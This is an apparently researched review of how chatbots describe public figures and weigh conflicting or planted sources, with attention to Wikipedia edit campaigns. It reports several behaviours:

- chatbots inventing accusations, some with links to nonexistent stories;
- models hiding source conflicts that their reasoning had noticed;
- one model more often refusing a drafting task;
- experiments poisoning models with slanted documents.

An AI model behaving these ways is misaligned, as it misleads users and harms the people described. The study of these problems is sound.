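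### Scoring how models describe public figures

Some researchers measure tone instead of accuracy. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people, mostly politicians or military figures. They took the names from Pantheon, a database of famous people drawn from Wikipedia, and kept only people with a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages.

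The researchers first asked each model something like "Tell me about Edward Snowden" in each of the six languages it supported. Then they opened a new conversation, showed the model its own answer as something "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose from five options, from "very negative" to "very positive". The first question resembles what an ordinary user might ask, and the second gets around models' tendency to refuse to give their opinion of a person.

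The scores varied with the language of the question and the model's country of origin. American models answering in English were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were mostly more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favorable than xAI's Grok to people associated with progressive causes, and less favorable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

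Each model graded its own descriptions, so the scores depend on both what the model wrote and how it graded. Two models could write the same paragraph about a politician, and one might grade it neutral and the other positive. Buyl and colleagues wanted to capture both, but users see only the descriptions. An audit of what users read would do better to have a single grader score every model's descriptions.

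A bigger obstacle to using the study to understand edit campaigns is that it relied on Wikipedia at three stages. The researchers used Wikipedia to decide who was famous enough to include. They then had GPT-4 assign political tags, including one for involvement in corruption, based on English Wikipedia summaries. If a campaign had put a corruption allegation at the top of a politician's article, GPT-4 might have applied that tag. The researchers also used Wikipedia summaries to check that each model was describing the right person.

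This last check was deliberately loose. GPT-4o compared each description with the Wikipedia summary and accepted it if both "vaguely" referred to the same person, even if the dates and places differed. A description that added an invented crime would probably have passed. The researchers discarded 14% of 307,307 answers because the model had refused to answer or the description didn't match, but this figure doesn't measure how many answers contained false statements about people.

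They also discarded all answers about a person in a given language if fewer than half of the models had produced a usable one. That makes sense for comparing attitudes, but it excludes the people models have the least information about. A councillor like Odile Farrant would never have made the list. The journalists' audit covered questions in the news, so it doesn't help her either. An audit of little-known people would also need a different answer key, built from local newspapers and public records, because a short Wikipedia article may itself be suspect.

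Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) compared seven raw models with the chatbots made from them and found that geopolitical bias arose during post-training, not pretraining, and that the language of the question amplified it. If this holds more widely, how favorably a chatbot describes one country's leaders may have little to do with Wikipedia. Waight and colleagues did shift a model's answers about China by training it on slanted articles, but their experiment shows what concentrated exposure to such text can do, whereas Bladon studied where the bias in existing models came from.

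### Sentiment around politicians' names

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) tried to connect the tone of Wikipedia's text directly to the tone of a model's. The study began with 1,628 names and terms, including those of American politicians, judges, journalists and news organizations. It used GPT-3.5 to rate how each was mentioned in a sample of Wikipedia paragraphs, as negative, neutral or positive. In most groups, right-leaning names appeared in somewhat more negative contexts than left-leaning ones. There was no meaningful difference among British members of Parliament or American think tanks.

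For the second part, Rozado used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. He made one set from all of Wikipedia and obtained another from OpenAI. In each set, he measured how close the political names were to a standard list of positive and negative words. The two sets of measurements were mildly to moderately correlated. In City Journal, Rozado called this "preliminary evidence" of "a slight similarity" in political bias.

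A correlation like this could arise even if OpenAI had never used Wikipedia. If newspapers write harshly about a senator, Wikipedia's editors summarize the coverage, and OpenAI trains on the same newspapers, the senator's name will end up near negative words in both sets. Rozado rules out the possibility that OpenAI's models influenced Wikipedia, which is reasonable for text from 2022. He concedes that some hidden factor might have influenced both, but concludes that Wikipedia most likely influenced the models. It probably did to some degree, since OpenAI trained its earlier models on Wikipedia. But the correlation can't show how much of the tone came from Wikipedia, and a negative association in an embedding doesn't establish that a chatbot would describe the senator negatively.

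Rozado also found that raw models showed no strong ideological leanings on political tests, and that the leanings appeared only after companies trained them to be chatbots. This fits Bladon's result two years later, though Rozado cautions that raw models are hard to test.

In a Signpost review also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Bayer (2024) questioned the first part of the study. Rozado had not compared GPT-3.5's scores with those of human readers. Eight of the ten groups of people and organizations were American, so Rozado was largely measuring an international encyclopedia by American standards. He also assumed that a neutral encyclopedia's articles would be equally favorable to both sides. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should reflect what reliable sources have published, which could be less flattering to one side than the other.

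Bayer also looked at some of the scored paragraphs. One that earned the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank, a positive score describes a former officeholder's charity work and mentions the institute only as one of several affiliations. The scores for individuals are just as hard to interpret. Among Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the most negative average and Scott Morrison tied for the most positive, yet both were Australian prime ministers from the same conservative party.

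### Inventions, mix-ups and repeated claims

Some people have complained that models made false statements about them, and a few have gone to court. An edit campaign can be the source of a false statement only if the model is repeating what the campaign wrote, either directly or through other publications. Auditors therefore first need to establish whether the model made the statement up or confused two people.

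Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organization. The journalist had asked for a summary of a real lawsuit that did not involve Walters. The journalist soon found that the accusation was false and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact.

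Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons. The accusation was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf in March 2025. Noyb said it had searched newspaper archives for someone ChatGPT might have confused with Holmen and had found nobody. OpenAI replied that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that adding web search had since improved accuracy.

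Both cases look like inventions. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, seems to have been confused with other businesses. It sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. The attorney general had sued other businesses in the solar industry, but according to Wolf River, none of the pages Google linked to said it was among those sued. Google said that most of its overviews are accurate but that mistakes can happen, and that it had acted quickly to fix this one.

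In April 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, whose chatbot had said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. He says he was at home in Tennessee. Meta settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias. In October he sued Google, alleging that its models had accused him of serious crimes and supported the accusations with links to nonexistent news stories. Google said that most of the claims concerned errors by its older chatbot Bard that it had addressed in 2023, and that a creative user can get any chatbot to say something misleading. If Starbuck's account of the links is right, Google's models fabricated the accusations. The origin of the Meta chatbot's claim is less clear.

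None of the plaintiffs in these complaints blames a Wikipedia edit. But lawsuits are a poor sample of what models get wrong about people, because defamation law deals with false statements. A biography that dwells on one bad year or leaves out an acquittal usually contains no false sentence to sue over, and a chatbot that repeats it won't add one. Edit campaigns are most likely to cause errors of emphasis and omission like these, which are the least likely to reach court.

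Some of the answers that Buyl and colleagues discarded show milder forms of the same two failures. When asked about Dmitry Pavlov, the Chinese model Baichuan described a physiologist famous for his work with dogs, evidently Ivan Pavlov. Teuken, a German model, gave the Belgian footballer Romelu Lukaku an extra surname and the wrong date and place of birth.

Chatbots can also misread the evidence they are given. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in 2026 that Grok and one version of Gemini had mistaken a Bengali-language Green Party campaign video for a celebration of an election win. The video was presumably genuine, so removing bad sources would not have prevented the mistake.

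Tests by the Guardian, described in *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* (republished by Ammon News), found a clearer case of repetition. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the newspaper asked it directly about well-known falsehoods, such as those about the HIV/Aids epidemic, but it did on more obscure subjects. It repeated stronger claims about the Iranian government's links to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell than Wikipedia makes, and cited Grokipedia for them. Those claims may be true, but Grokipedia is their most likely source, because the answer matched the cited page and went beyond Wikipedia's version.

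An auditor who suspects that a model is repeating a claim from a web page can ask the same question many times in new conversations. Invented details tend to change between answers, while copied ones tend to stay the same. The auditor can then look for an earlier appearance of the claim on the web or in the Wikipedia article's revision history, and repeat the question with search turned off. If the claim disappears, the model probably got it from a page it fetched.

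A false statement can combine repetition and invention. Farrant's article says that auditors criticized a committee she chaired. A chatbot might turn this into "auditors criticized Farrant for poor record-keeping", which neither the article nor the auditors said. The chatbot would have introduced the error, but it would not have made this particular error without the edit. Someone auditing the chatbot who checks only whether the false sentence appears on Wikipedia would classify it as an invention and miss the campaign's part in it.

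An audit can also easily blame the wrong component. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, a 2026 audit of answers in Persian about Iran, replaced two earlier reports after its makers realized that, for some models, they had been testing an outside search index instead of the model's own search. When they rebuilt and reran the study, much of what they had called the "personality" of different models turned out to come from the search system. The wording of the question also had a large effect on every model. A biased answer about a politician may therefore reflect a biased question or a poor search engine more than anything the model learned in training.

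### Reports that Wikipedia edits have tilted chatbots

Several advocates and journalists say that edit campaigns have already changed what chatbots tell people. The most detailed report is The Cipher Brief's *How Anonymous Wikipedia Editors Influence Global Narratives* (2026), in which Toby Dershowitz and Ashley Rindsberg allege that one pseudonymous editor has made Wikipedia's articles on the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera more favorable to it. Dershowitz works for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which calls itself a non-partisan research institute. *Who won a 14th century battle* (Bri and Kolbe, 2026) describes it as a pro-Israel lobbying group.

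According to Dershowitz and Rindsberg, the editor wrote more than 40% of the current text of the main article on the network and 68% of the one on the "Al Jazeera effect", the idea that the network has helped democratize Arab media. The introduction to the article on the Arabic channel said that four Arab governments had demanded the network's closure in 2017. In October 2023 the editor moved that sentence to a section on controversies. In June 2024 the editor removed the "state media" label from the summary box on Al Jazeera English, arguing that partial government funding was not enough to justify it.

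Dershowitz and Rindsberg acknowledge that no public evidence links the editor to Qatar or Al Jazeera, but call the inference "strong". Some of their reasons are weak. For example, they find it telling that the editor paid $37 to read an academic paper, but committed volunteers sometimes spend money on a hobby. Their article includes no reply from the editor.

They also say that answers from Google and ChatGPT about Al Jazeera draw heavily on Wikipedia, and that the major models are trained on its articles. Both statements may well be true, but they report no chatbot's answers from before or after any of these edits, so the effect on models is an inference. That inference calls for caution because, by their own description, the main article still named the Qatari government as the network's primary funder. A chatbot that read the page would have found the fact they consider most important.

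They call the process "citogenesis", or circular sourcing, at an institutional scale. The term doesn't fit well, because the claims they describe did not start on Wikipedia. They say that Qatar funds both the network and the university campus where a scholar wrote favorably about it, and that Wikipedia cites the scholar. If they are right, the problem is that the sources are not independent, and checking where the claim first appeared would not reveal this.

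In a separate project, FDD tested chatbots but not the effect of edits. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three international conflicts and told them to cite their sources. FDD (2026) reports that "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57% of the responses, with Al Jazeera among the most common sources. That figure counts every answer with at least one link to such an outlet. If each answer had ten links and each link had an 8% chance of leading to one of these outlets, about 57% of answers would be counted. An answer can also link to an outlet without repeating a false claim, and a chatbot can find Al Jazeera through a search engine without reading anything on Wikipedia.

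Rindsberg has made a similar argument about Iran in the Daily Mail. AI Productivity's *Investigation Claims Iranian Propaganda Reaches ChatGPT Through Wikipedia Pipeline* summarizes the allegation that editors connected to the Iranian government removed references to human rights abuses and to crimes by Hamas. It concludes that the edits must affect models' answers because models train on Wikipedia. The summary doesn't describe any comparison of answers before and after an edit. Training experiments suggest that an edit's influence depends on how much other text about the same subject is in a model's training data, and a great deal has been written about Hamas.

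In a follow-up, The Jerusalem Post counted links to 21 Iranian media sites that it classed as state-controlled or tied to the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

| Wikipedia edition | Links to the 21 sites |
|---|---|
| Persian | 52,989 |
| English | 17,557 |
| Arabic | 7,341 |
| Spanish | 778 |
| Total | 78,665 |

The English figure is well below the 29,000 citations to Iranian state media that Rindsberg reported, perhaps because the two used different lists of sites. The newspaper also gives a "historical estimate" of 157,330, which is supposed to include deleted links, and a maximum of 275,327, which includes indirect influence. The first is exactly twice the number of links the newspaper found and the second is three and a half times that number, so both look like the same count multiplied by an assumed factor.

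The English article with the most links was a list of military equipment made in Iran. Others near the top covered the country's Covid-19 epidemic, an Iranian actor and a football league. The Jerusalem Post accepts that many of the citations may be legitimate, and a state news agency is an obvious source for a football result. The newspaper also found that suspicious edits cluster in Tehran's working hours, but ordinary Iranians are also awake then. It did not test any chatbots, so its count doesn't show whether the links affect their answers.

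HonestReporting campaigns against what it regards as media bias against Israel. Its *Wikipedia* news page lists a November 3, 2026 item called "How Wikipedia's Anti-Israel Edits Influence AI Answers". The title is a causal claim, and a chatbot answer that merely resembles the current Wikipedia article would be weak evidence for it.

Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) questioned chatbots in their work on the Pravda network, and their *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini had used material from Pravda sites. But the chatbots could have found those sites directly rather than through links on Wikipedia. To show that Wikipedia played a part, the researchers would have needed a chatbot to repeat a Pravda claim that it could have got only from a Wikipedia article.

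An auditor can test a live chatbot before and after an edit, but only by starting before the edit happens or saving answers routinely. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 200 times what Al Jazeera is, and 60% of the answers call it state media. After an editor removes that label from Wikipedia, the auditor asks another 200 times, and 45% do. The drop of 15 percentage points is about three times the standard error (about 5 points), so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With only 20 answers before and 20 after, the standard error would be about 16 points, and the same drop would be very weak evidence of a change.

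Even the larger test could mislead if the company updated its model or search system in the meantime. The auditor should ask the same question about a few other state-funded broadcasters whose Wikipedia articles nobody has changed. If the share of answers calling those broadcasters state media fell by 12 points, the edit could account for only about 3 points of the drop for Al Jazeera.

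## Experiments on how models treat conflicting sources

Researchers can change only the documents in a laboratory experiment while keeping the model and question the same, which they cannot do when auditing a live chatbot. Many researchers have used this approach to study what a model does when two sources contradict each other or what it learned in training.

### How the tests work

*FutureBench* (2026) follows the usual design. To find out what a model already knows, the researchers first ask it a question without any documents and tell it to decline if it doesn't know the answer. They then ask again with a passage attached, varying the quality of the passage and the instructions about which source to prioritize.

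Researchers can separately record which source an answer follows and whether it mentions that the sources disagree. A model may follow the better source without mentioning the other, or mention both and follow the worse one.

### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors tag passages that contradict each other. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) confirmed 130 of these contradictions and turned them into 253 test questions, each with two passages that support different answers. In one pair, the first passage says three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse and the second says two do. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both versions and favored neither.

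The researchers graded five models' answers to 48 of the questions by hand. When told only to answer from the passages, the models got between one and five right. When told to watch for contradictions, the best model, Llama 3 70B, improved from five to 21, but GPT-4 improved only from three to five. All five models are now long out of date.

GPT-4 found about 88% of the contradictions when Hou and colleagues asked it to look for them. But when they edited the passages to agree and asked again, it correctly said the passages agreed only 44% of the time and otherwise reported a conflict that didn't exist. A model's warning about conflicting sources is therefore of little use unless researchers also measure how often it gives one when the sources agree.

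Editors have tagged only the contradictions they noticed. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for others with a system that searches the encyclopedia for evidence against a statement. They took 700 random facts from a November 2024 snapshot of the English Wikipedia. The system flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23, or 3.3% of the sample, contradicted something else on the site. At that rate, a biography with 100 factual statements would have about three that another part of Wikipedia contradicts. The true rate is probably higher, because the system misses some contradictions.

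Semnani and colleagues also built a test set of 955 facts, about a third of them contradicted elsewhere on Wikipedia. Given one contradicted fact and one consistent fact, the best automatic detector would rate the contradicted one as more suspect about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More than half of the contradictions involved numbers, and nearly a quarter were between numbers that differed by one, often years. An edit campaign might add a false date, but most documented campaigns moved, softened or deleted true statements, which doesn't create contradictions.

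### Conflicting search results

Search results disagree for many reasons, and only some involve an error. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with about nine web pages each, mostly from Google searches. Annotators sorted the questions by the kind of disagreement among the pages, and the researchers defined a suitable type of answer for each kind. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, gave that type of answer.

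| Kind of disagreement | Questions | Suitable answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 78% |
| Sources give different answers that can all be true | 115 | 83% |
| Sources hold opposing opinions or report opposing findings | 115 | 36% |
| Some sources are out of date or wrong | 67 | 74% |

When sources expressed opposing opinions, the model often gave only one side, or gave several but leaned heavily toward one. Its score on these questions rose from 36% to 73% when Cattan and colleagues had it name the kind of disagreement before answering. But when the sources agreed, it sometimes hedged unnecessarily.

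Another language model graded the answers and matched human graders on 89 of 100 examples. Only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation, so the test is weak evidence of how models handle false claims. The researchers think misinformation is rare among top search results. That is plausible for the general questions they used, but less so for searches about a little-known candidate.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) added the false claims themselves in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. Most of their 500 questions are ambiguous. For example, "When was Michael Jordan born?" has one answer for the basketball player and another for a professor of the same name. Some of the documents support the right answers, some are irrelevant, and in others the researchers replaced the answer with a wrong one. A model had to give every right answer and no wrong ones. Among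 models given all the documents at once, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 32.6%.

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of documents supporting each answer. When three documents supported one right answer and only one supported another, Llama was more likely to leave out the second, and its score fell by up to 8%. Adding up to three documents with the same false answer cut its score by 46%. The model's answers depended partly on how many documents supported a claim, which is a poor measure of accuracy when sites copy the claim from each other.

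To address this, the researchers gave each document to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate, so that they would still consider a lone source. This helped a lot on a simpler test of contradictory documents, but on the researchers' own questions it raised Llama's score only from 32.6% to 34.4%.

### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models still follow a wrong document surprisingly often. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models on 86 questions in health, psychology and economics. All five already answered these questions correctly at least 80% of the time. The researchers then gave them an encyclopedia-style document that argued for a wrong answer.

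The models switched to the wrong answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude resisted best. Across these questions and two older sets, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict to the user. Gemini and the open models often noted it in their reasoning, which chat products tend to hide, but left it out of the answer.

Luo and colleagues also put the false documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude more often refused. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, so they would probably miss many of the false claims that a careful edit campaign makes about a person.

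The study used textbook facts that the models had learned well. A model will have learned much less about a councillor, so it would presumably be more likely to accept a false claim about one, though the study didn't test this.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which run many searches before they write a report. Adding a single plausible document with a false answer cut the accuracy of an agent built on GPT-5.4 by 48 percentage points, even though the true records were still available to check it against.

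A model may also have learned both sides of a disagreement in training but recall only one. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about facts with two documented versions. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birthday as August 26 and others as August 27. The researchers asked 32 models these questions without giving them any documents. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both versions 52.4% of the time and only one version most of the rest of the time.

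Pan and colleagues compared these results with the number of documents for each version in a collection of web pages. Models were more likely to give both versions when the rarer one appeared in more documents, and to give only one when the more common one did. This is a correlation, and the web pages were not any particular model's training data, but it suggests that a model will recall a subject's denial alongside the accusation only if the denial is also widely covered. On average, models gave both versions for 39% of questions about people, organizations and events, but for only 12% of those about government and civic affairs, the field closest to a local councillor's record.

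### What makes a source persuasive

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that a passage's relevance to the question mattered most in whether models sided with it. They gave models two real web passages that disagreed on a question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and measured how often the model sided with each passage against passages from the other side. Scientific references and a neutral tone had little effect on this rate or even lowered it. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised it considerably.

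A Wikipedia biography has this advantage because its first sentence identifies the person. But Wan and colleagues did not show the models where each passage came from, so they could not have found an effect of the publisher's reputation.

In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested how publisher labels affect the choices of 12 models. They showed each model two versions of a news story with the same meaning, labeled them with different publishers, and asked which met higher journalistic standards. The larger models had clear and similar favorite publishers. In a second test, models chose among real articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Most models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the labels, the choices largely followed the labels. Telling the models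 not to be biased hardly reduced the bias.

The form of a source's name also affected which source models chose. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle. Khan and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by imitating a trusted name. They studied news outlets, academic publications and online shops, so their results don't show how models rank encyclopedias. The results also don't show whether a model that chooses an article treats the article's claims as true.

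Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, came closer to measuring belief. They used fictional people, places and organizations from an existing dataset, so the models could not know anything about them. Each of 13 open models saw two tables, altered to disagree on one detail such as a person's nationality, and had to pick an answer. The researchers then added an invented source to each table and measured how the probability of each answer changed. If an answer went from 50% to 60% when its table was attributed to a government agency, that counted as a preference of 10 percentage points.

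The models generally trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, and private individuals and social media users least. But this order was easy to overturn. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a social media claim, which they presented in three ways.

| The social media side | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 6 |
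| Two identical tables from two users | 34 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim when it appeared in two tables, even when both tables came from the same user. They stayed with the government's claim when a single table named two users. This suggests the models responded mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people supporting the claim. Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

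Circular sourcing gives a chatbot this kind of input, because it repeats one claim in several documents, while a council's own record of events may appear only once. Schuster and colleagues also trained one small model to respond to repeated text as it had responded to the same text shown once. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. It worked on kinds of sources missing from the training examples, but only with the same tidy tables.

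Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found less evidence that repetition affects research agents. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, they planted documents that supported false conclusions and counted how often the agents' reports endorsed those conclusions. Authoritative sourcing and presentation style affected how often this happened, but documents beyond the first had limited influence. Perhaps the first document had already produced most of the effect, or perhaps agents that read over many steps are less sensitive to repetition than a model choosing between short tables. Either way, the effect of repetition in real products may be smaller than the 30 points in the table.

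### Training with source labels

A model's preference for certain publishers could come from training, but Khan and colleagues did not establish the cause of the preferences they found. They checked whether the favored outlets appear more often near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training data, and found that this did not explain the ranking. Three other groups have shown that a model can learn to treat text differently according to a label.

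Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained small models on biographies of invented people mixed with a large amount of junk text. The junk greatly reduced how many facts from the useful biographies the models stored. Adding a label to the useful text, similar to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, reversed much of the loss. The models learned to favor the labeled text without explicit instruction, because storing its facts improved their predictions.

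In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model would rely more on sources that had been reliable earlier in its training. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless strings and trained the model on definitions that said who each string stood for. Each definition began with one of two random tags, and only the definitions with one of the tags matched the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags. It made more use of those with the tag that had marked matching definitions, although nothing in the new text showed that they were more accurate.

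In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao and colleagues put each document's web domain in front of its text for most of pretraining. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched a normally trained one while using a third less data. Starting a prompt with "wikipedia.org" made the model's output less harmful. The researchers wanted to make training cheaper and did not test whether the model gave Wikipedia more weight than other sites.

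Together, these results suggest how a model could come to rely on Wikipedia as a whole. Most training text labeled "wikipedia.org" agrees with newspapers, textbooks and other documents, so learning from it improves the model's predictions elsewhere. The model learns to give more weight to any text with that label, including text from a page that an editor with a grudge has been rewriting for a year.

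This helps a campaign because the label identifies only the site, and reliability varies from page to page. Suppose 97% of statements on a site are fair, but only 70% of those in its little-read biographies of politicians. A model that goes only by the site's name will treat the biographies as 97% reliable. The thousands of volunteers who keep the chemistry and geography articles accurate therefore unintentionally make the model more likely to trust whatever someone adds to the page on Odile Farrant.

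A model might learn finer distinctions, such as that Wikipedia's short political biographies agree with other sources less often than its chemistry articles do, but few of those biographies have enough independent coverage for a model to learn this. Companies rarely say whether they train with domain labels, and nobody appears to have tested the idea on an edit campaign. Researchers could test it by placing the same slanted biographies under two labels, one whose other pages are accurate and one whose other pages are inaccurate.

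### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

A model that relied too heavily on a site would do less harm if it expressed uncertainty when it was likely to be wrong. Its stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the claims it labels 90% certain are true.

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether models' stated confidence matched their accuracy using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, many of which ask for a person's name or a date. Models gave each answer with a confidence percentage. Answers with higher percentages were more often right, but the percentages from models of the time were far higher than their actual accuracy.

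*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) examined how evidence changes a model's confidence, using science, trivia and arithmetic questions. Evidence for the right answer raised confidence in every model tested, while conflicting evidence tended to leave confidence low. This is sensible, but it helps users only if the doubt appears in the answer, and Luo and colleagues showed that it often doesn't.

Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with the extra option "Can't be answered", which was the best choice when two tables disagreed and neither had a source. Most of the 13 models still gave it little probability. The three OLMo 2 models gave it between 0.2% and 1%, and only one model, a version of Qwen 2.5, gave it more than 50%, at 59%.

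There seems to be no good calibration test specifically for claims about living people. Such a test would need a reliable answer key for obscure people as well as famous ones, and would have to score "was accused of" separately from "did". Even a perfectly calibrated model could mislead people about Farrant by reporting the auditors' criticism with justified certainty but leaving out the clearance.

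### How far the tests resemble a disputed biography

Most of these tests use conflicts that are easy to state and grade, such as two different dates or a false name in place of a true one. Some are even simpler than they look. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapted the debate method of Wang and colleagues to documents in Chinese and English, and it beat ordinary models on a synthetic test. But fixed rules for extracting answers got a perfect score on the same test, because the documents followed a template. When the researchers rewrote the documents in more natural language, the new method did worse than the ordinary models.

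Pan and colleagues also removed harmful allegations and sensitive personal details from their question set, so their figure for people reflects how models handle disagreements over matters such as birthdays, not accusations of fraud.

The sources for a disputed biography often don't contradict each other. Farrant's Wikipedia article reports only the auditors' criticism, while the local paper also reports the clearance. Cattan and colleagues would probably class these as different answers that can both be true, a category Gemini handled well 83% of the time. But that result applies only when the model has both documents. If the search returns only the Wikipedia article and its copies, even a model that scores perfectly on every test in this field would leave out the clearance.

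Wikipedia's edit wars may be the best starting point for a more realistic test. *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a set of 11,378 questions and answers, uses the number of reverts to estimate how disputed a fact is. Researchers could choose biographies in the same way, give a model each side's version along with the newspaper reports that both sides cite, and have people who know the subject judge the whole answer. They would also need to run the test with some of the reports missing, because that is usually the case when someone asks a chatbot about a person few journalists have covered.

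## How a model should weigh contested sources and state its doubt

In laboratory tests, many models chose whichever claim appeared in more documents. That is reasonable if each writer checked the claim separately, but not if the writers copied each other.

### Five reports or one

Suppose a website alleges that a politician failed to declare a gift. Before reading any news reports, a careful person might give the allegation a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a newspaper is four times as likely to report a true allegation of this kind as a false one. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4.

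If the odds that an allegation is true start at 1 to 9, and each independent newspaper report multiplies them by 4, five such reports raise the odds to 1,024 to 9, a probability of about 99%. If four of the newspapers copied the first, their reports add nothing, and the odds rise only to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A chatbot could retrieve the same five documents in either case.

Newspapers that don't copy each other can still rely on the same source. If five reporters each interview the same rival of the politician, their stories all rest on one person's word. A model can sometimes detect this by checking the sources named in each story, but not if the stories all cite "critics".

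### Finding copies through shared mistakes

Web pages seldom show where a claim came from. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) argued that systems that combine data from many sites need to detect when one site depends on another. That same year, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava showed in *Integrating Conflicting Data* how software could do this without a record of who copied whom.

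Their method relies on shared mistakes. Two sites that give the same wrong answer probably got it from the same place, because there are usually many ways to be wrong, while two that give the same right answer may each have looked it up. The table shows the results of their formulas with the settings they used in one test: a site working alone is wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other site.

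| Two sites' answers to one question | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 64% | 77% | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.04% | 16% | Multiplied by 400 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7% | Divided by 5 |

If the initial chance that one site copies the other is 20%, one shared mistake raises it to 99%, while ten shared right answers raise it only to 61%.

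To find the sites that copied, the software needs an estimate of which answers are wrong, but that estimate depends on which sites copied. Dong and colleagues therefore have the software estimate which sites copied, give the copies less weight, take a new vote on the answers, and use the result to improve its estimate of the copying. It normally repeats these steps until the answers stop changing.

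In their example, five websites list the employers of five computer scientists. The first site is right about all five people, and the last two mostly copy the third. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Discounting the copies corrects two of these, and giving more weight to accurate sites corrects the third. But software that weighted sites by accuracy without looking for copies would do harm, because the third site and its copiers won most of the votes and would look the most accurate.

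Dong and colleagues also tried the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores, covering 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. The most common author list was right for 71 books. Weighting stores by accuracy alone raised this to 79, discounting copies alone raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87. A majority vote among the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right only 58% of the time, so being widely copied was not a sign of accuracy.

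The method gives copiers some weight, because a copier may check some of what it takes. If each of the four later newspapers had a one-in-five chance of having reached the allegation about the gift on its own, the five reports would count as 1.8 independent ones. The probability would then be about 57%.

Biographies are harder to check than book covers because nobody can look up whether a politician is "controversial". The sentence about Odile Farrant's committee is true, so sites that copy it share no false statement, but they may share an omission. Dong and colleagues counted a list of authors as wrong if it left someone out, and software could similarly count an account of the audit as wrong if it left out the clearance.

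A shared omission would be weaker evidence of copying than a shared made-up detail, because writers short of space often leave out the same things. If there are two possible wrong answers instead of 100, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 400. Distinctive wording that appears on several sites would probably be better evidence.

### What survival on a page proves

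A claim on Wikipedia is also better supported if many people have read it and left it alone. Suppose each reader has a 30% chance of catching and removing a false claim, independently of the others. A false claim then survives one reader 70% of the time, but ten readers only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). A claim that ten such readers have left in place is therefore much less likely to be false than a new one.

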